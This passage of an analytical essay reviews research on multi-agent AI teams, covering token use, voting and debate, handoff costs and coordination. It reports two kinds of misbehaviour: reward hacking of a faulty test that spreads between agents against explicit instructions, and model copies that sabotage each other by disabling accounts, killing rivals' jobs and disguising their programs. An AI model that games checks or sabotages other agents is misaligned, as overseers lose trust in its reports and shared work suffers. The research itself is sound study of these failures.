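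A single agent used about four times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as an ordinary chat. The team used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens.

A single agent can't always spend that many, because its context, the text it can take into account at once, fills up. Each subagent has a context of its own. This is a real advantage of the organisation, but a single agent can get much of it in other ways. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to create and direct subagents, and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives these scores on BrowseComp:

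| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 60.6% |
| One agent that discards old context | 74.9% |
| Agent swarm | 78.4% |

The swarm's reported gain was 17.8 points, but a single agent with better context management gained 14.3. The swarm did better on WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts, where it scored 79.0% against the single agent's 72.7% and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Because the subagents run at the same time, finishing faster doesn't necessarily mean using less computation.

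Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also compares two ways of searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. A swarm of 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview, which shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Per token, the swarm found three times as many. But about half of the swarm's finds were outside the directories the independent agents had been told to search, and inside those directories the two methods had similar yields. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so the swarm's main advantage was probably that it could choose where to look.

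### Voting as a fair opponent

The simplest way to use more computing without organising agents into a team is to ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies using this method as a baseline. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared against repeated answers from one model.

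One of the nine studies shows why. Across 14 pairs of models and tests, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A vote among the five agents' first answers, before any of them had read the others', would have scored 74.7% and used less computation than the debate.

The teams in the audit were, on average, 4.2 percentage points behind baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so this average probably understates how well teams do in the wider literature.

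Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Three rounds take 15 calls to the model, but because the copies also read each other's messages, the debate used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers. The debaters scored 56.7% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% using 29% fewer tokens. By the end, the debaters agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16% of the questions, compared with 2% for five separate answers.

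*PACE* includes a simple model of how talking can make a group worse. Suppose that each round of debate corrects a wrong agent with probability a, and misleads a right one with probability b. As long as a + b is no more than 1, the agents' average accuracy moves steadily towards

a / (a + b)

If a is 20% and b is 10%, this is 67%. Agents that start out right half the time will improve, and agents that start at 80% will get worse. A model like this would produce a saturation point like the one Kim and colleagues describe, but its level would depend on how persuasive right and wrong answers are, so there is no reason for it to be 45% everywhere.

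*The More the Better?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at finding defects in financial documents. Teams used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens as single agents. With Claude Haiku 5.5 and two Qwen3.5 models, the teams caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the disguised defects but also raised more false alarms. A single Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent caught every defect, while the Sonnet 5.5 team missed two and raised 15 more false alarms.

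### The cost of passing context

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if every agent starts with the same evidence, messages between them can't add information about the answer and can only be a way of doing more computing. For communication to add something else, the agents have to know different things, make different mistakes or have access to an outside check. Knowing different things gave two specialists their advantage over copies in the last two sections, but that advantage depends on the specialists telling each other what they know.

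Present-day agents are often bad at pooling what they know. Psychologists test this in human groups with "hidden profile" problems, in which the facts that everyone has favour a wrong choice and the facts that would correct it are scattered among the members. Anthropic gave such problems to groups of four agents choosing between two options. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running the other Claude models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Members kept a decisive fact to themselves, or mentioned it and then gave way to the majority.

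Dividing a job among agents therefore gives each one less to keep track of, but every handoff does some damage. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this trade-off formally. In the model, an agent becomes more likely to fail at a step as its context grows, up to some maximum. Splitting a job helps only if that rise is larger than the damage done by one handoff, and then only if the job is long enough. For example, if a fresh agent fails at 2% of its steps and an overloaded one at 10%, the rise is 8 percentage points. Splitting a long enough job then helps if a handoff does damage equivalent to 5 points, but never helps if the damage is equivalent to 9.

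In programming, dividing work between agents can make the result much worse. *The Specification Gap* (2026) compared one agent writing a piece of code with agents that each wrote part of it from an incomplete specification. The single agent's score fell from 88% to 55% as the specification became less complete, over four levels. Splitting the work lowered the score by about another 32 percentage points on average, for both Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Each part may have been reasonable on its own, but the agents had made different guesses about the whole program.

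Larger groups have more handoffs. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns that a team of n agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

A single agent took 7.2 turns in tests, while a team of ten would need about 157. On a fixed budget, this would leave each agent very little computing for its own work, so the estimated practical limit is three or four agents.

But the formula predicts poorly for other kinds of team. It predicts about 51,000 turns for 300 agents, whereas the K2.6 model runs up to 300 subagents for up to 4,000 steps in all, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. It can do this because the subagents work separately and send only their results to the main agent, much like the flat team that did well over slow links in the calculations based on Radner's model.

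That solution depends on work that can be split up. *Avalon-M1* (2026) recounts an experiment by Nicholas Carlini in which 16 agents took jobs from a shared list. Having many agents stopped helping when they all ran into the same large bug. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the tokens used per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose in larger teams as coordination took more of the effort.

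### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic tried a job with many more dependencies, telling groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in a shared codebase in 12 hours. It repeated this with five Claude models. All the games were bad. They ran too fast or too slowly for human players and had baffling interfaces.

The models failed in different ways, though. Eighty agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the code but merged few of them, because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Claude Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of what they wrote.

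The formal structure set by the prompts made little difference to the results. Anthropic told some groups of agents to organise themselves, gave others fixed roles, and appointed one agent as chief executive in a third set. This is some evidence against the idea that an automated firm mainly needs the right organisation chart, although a chief executive running on the same model as the other agents has no special ability to lead.

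Kim and colleagues found that in centralised teams doing web research, strong subagents under a weak coordinator did better than weak subagents under a strong one, for all three model families. Dwarkesh Patel's "mega-Sundar" would put enormous computing power at the top of the firm. One benchmark can't refute that idea, but in these teams the money would have been better spent on the subagents.

### Copies think alike and still fight

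Agents running on the same model make very similar choices. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started work on the game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents sharing a system for running jobs all tried to get ahead by asking for a turn up to 30 times a second. This could help a single agent, but it jammed the system when they all did it. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

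This supports the worry that copies would share each other's mistakes, but it doesn't show that they would share each other's goals. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to each rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon assumed that the others were sabotaging them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own programs as someone else's.

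Different instructions were enough to make copies with identical weights fight each other. Shulman's superorganism would need copies that put the group's aims above their individual tasks. The more recent Mythos 5 came closer, reaching a truce in 98% of 120 runs, though the Mythos models often locked the others out first. In some runs the copies agreed to hold a speed contest, and the losers gave up their original instructions.

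### How cheating spreads

A team's members also learn from each other's work, including its faults. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to write a program, but one of its tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass.

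Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The table collects results from several of them.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that had gone to an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
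| An accepted cheat, then an honest agent's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, then the same warning | 20% |

Agents seem to copy cheats for two reasons. First, they treat the label "accepted" as permission, since changing only the label on an identical cheat changed how many agents copied it. Second, the cheat gives them a working way to pass a test that honest code can't pass, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but it left the rejected code where other agents could read it.

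The cheating continued when the same agent moved on to a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Replacing workers regularly, as a clan might with short-lived copies, could therefore limit the damage.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three more rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% where they gave warnings. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison is not randomised, and an agent and its neighbours may all cheat because they are working on a problem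 that invites cheating. The smaller experiments give better evidence of cause, because Vaid changed only one line of the record in them.

Cheating did not spread on a second problem given to the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any of the experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Whether cheating spreads evidently depends on the model and the setting. A firm made of copies of one model might be almost immune to a given kind of cheating or vulnerable to it throughout, while a mixed workforce would probably fall somewhere between. All the tasks were programming problems with a single broken test, so other kinds of misconduct may spread differently.

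### From present-day teams to superintelligent ones

Some of these results should hold for minds of any ability, because they follow from the structure of the work and not from the weaknesses of GPT-5 or Claude. Messages between agents can't add information that none of them has. Dividing a job among agents doesn't help when each step needs the result of the previous one.

The numbers are much less likely to last. Within a few model generations, Claude models went from abandoning most of their shared code to merging it, and from failing hidden-profile problems to solving most of them. A finding from 2024 or 2025 that teams work best with four or eight agents applies mainly to the models of that year.

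Using more capable models may not fix every problem, either. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that larger models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. Larger models' arguments are more persuasive, even when they are wrong. In the debate model, a more capable agent may raise both a and b, and the outcome depends on which rises faster.

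Training agents to work together may affect a team's performance more than the agents' individual ability does. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI noted that many teams relied on elaborate prompts, and expected developers to start training agents to cooperate. Moonshot now trains its coordinator for that role, and *Avalon-M1* trains whole organisations of agents on rewards that they earn collectively. Most of the teams in the experiments above had no such training, which may explain their failures as much as their organisation does.

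The teams measured so far have also been small. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents, using older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini. As the groups grew 64-fold, the largest chains of activity set off by one event grew nearly a hundredfold for some kinds of interaction. The agents were better at starting new lines of work than at merging the results. Vaid's networks were half the size of the largest of these groups and their members never had to build anything together, while Kimi's 300 subagents mostly work apart. An automated firm with a million copies working for years on connected problems is far outside this range, so Fairthorne's old warning about experiments with too few parts fully applies.

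The tests themselves may be the worst guide to how useful a superintelligent organisation would be. Researchers pick tasks that a single agent can sometimes do, so that they have something to compare the team with. But people would want a superintelligent organisation for problems that no member could solve alone in any amount of time. For those problems, even a clumsy, expensive team that succeeded once in a hundred attempts would be worth having.
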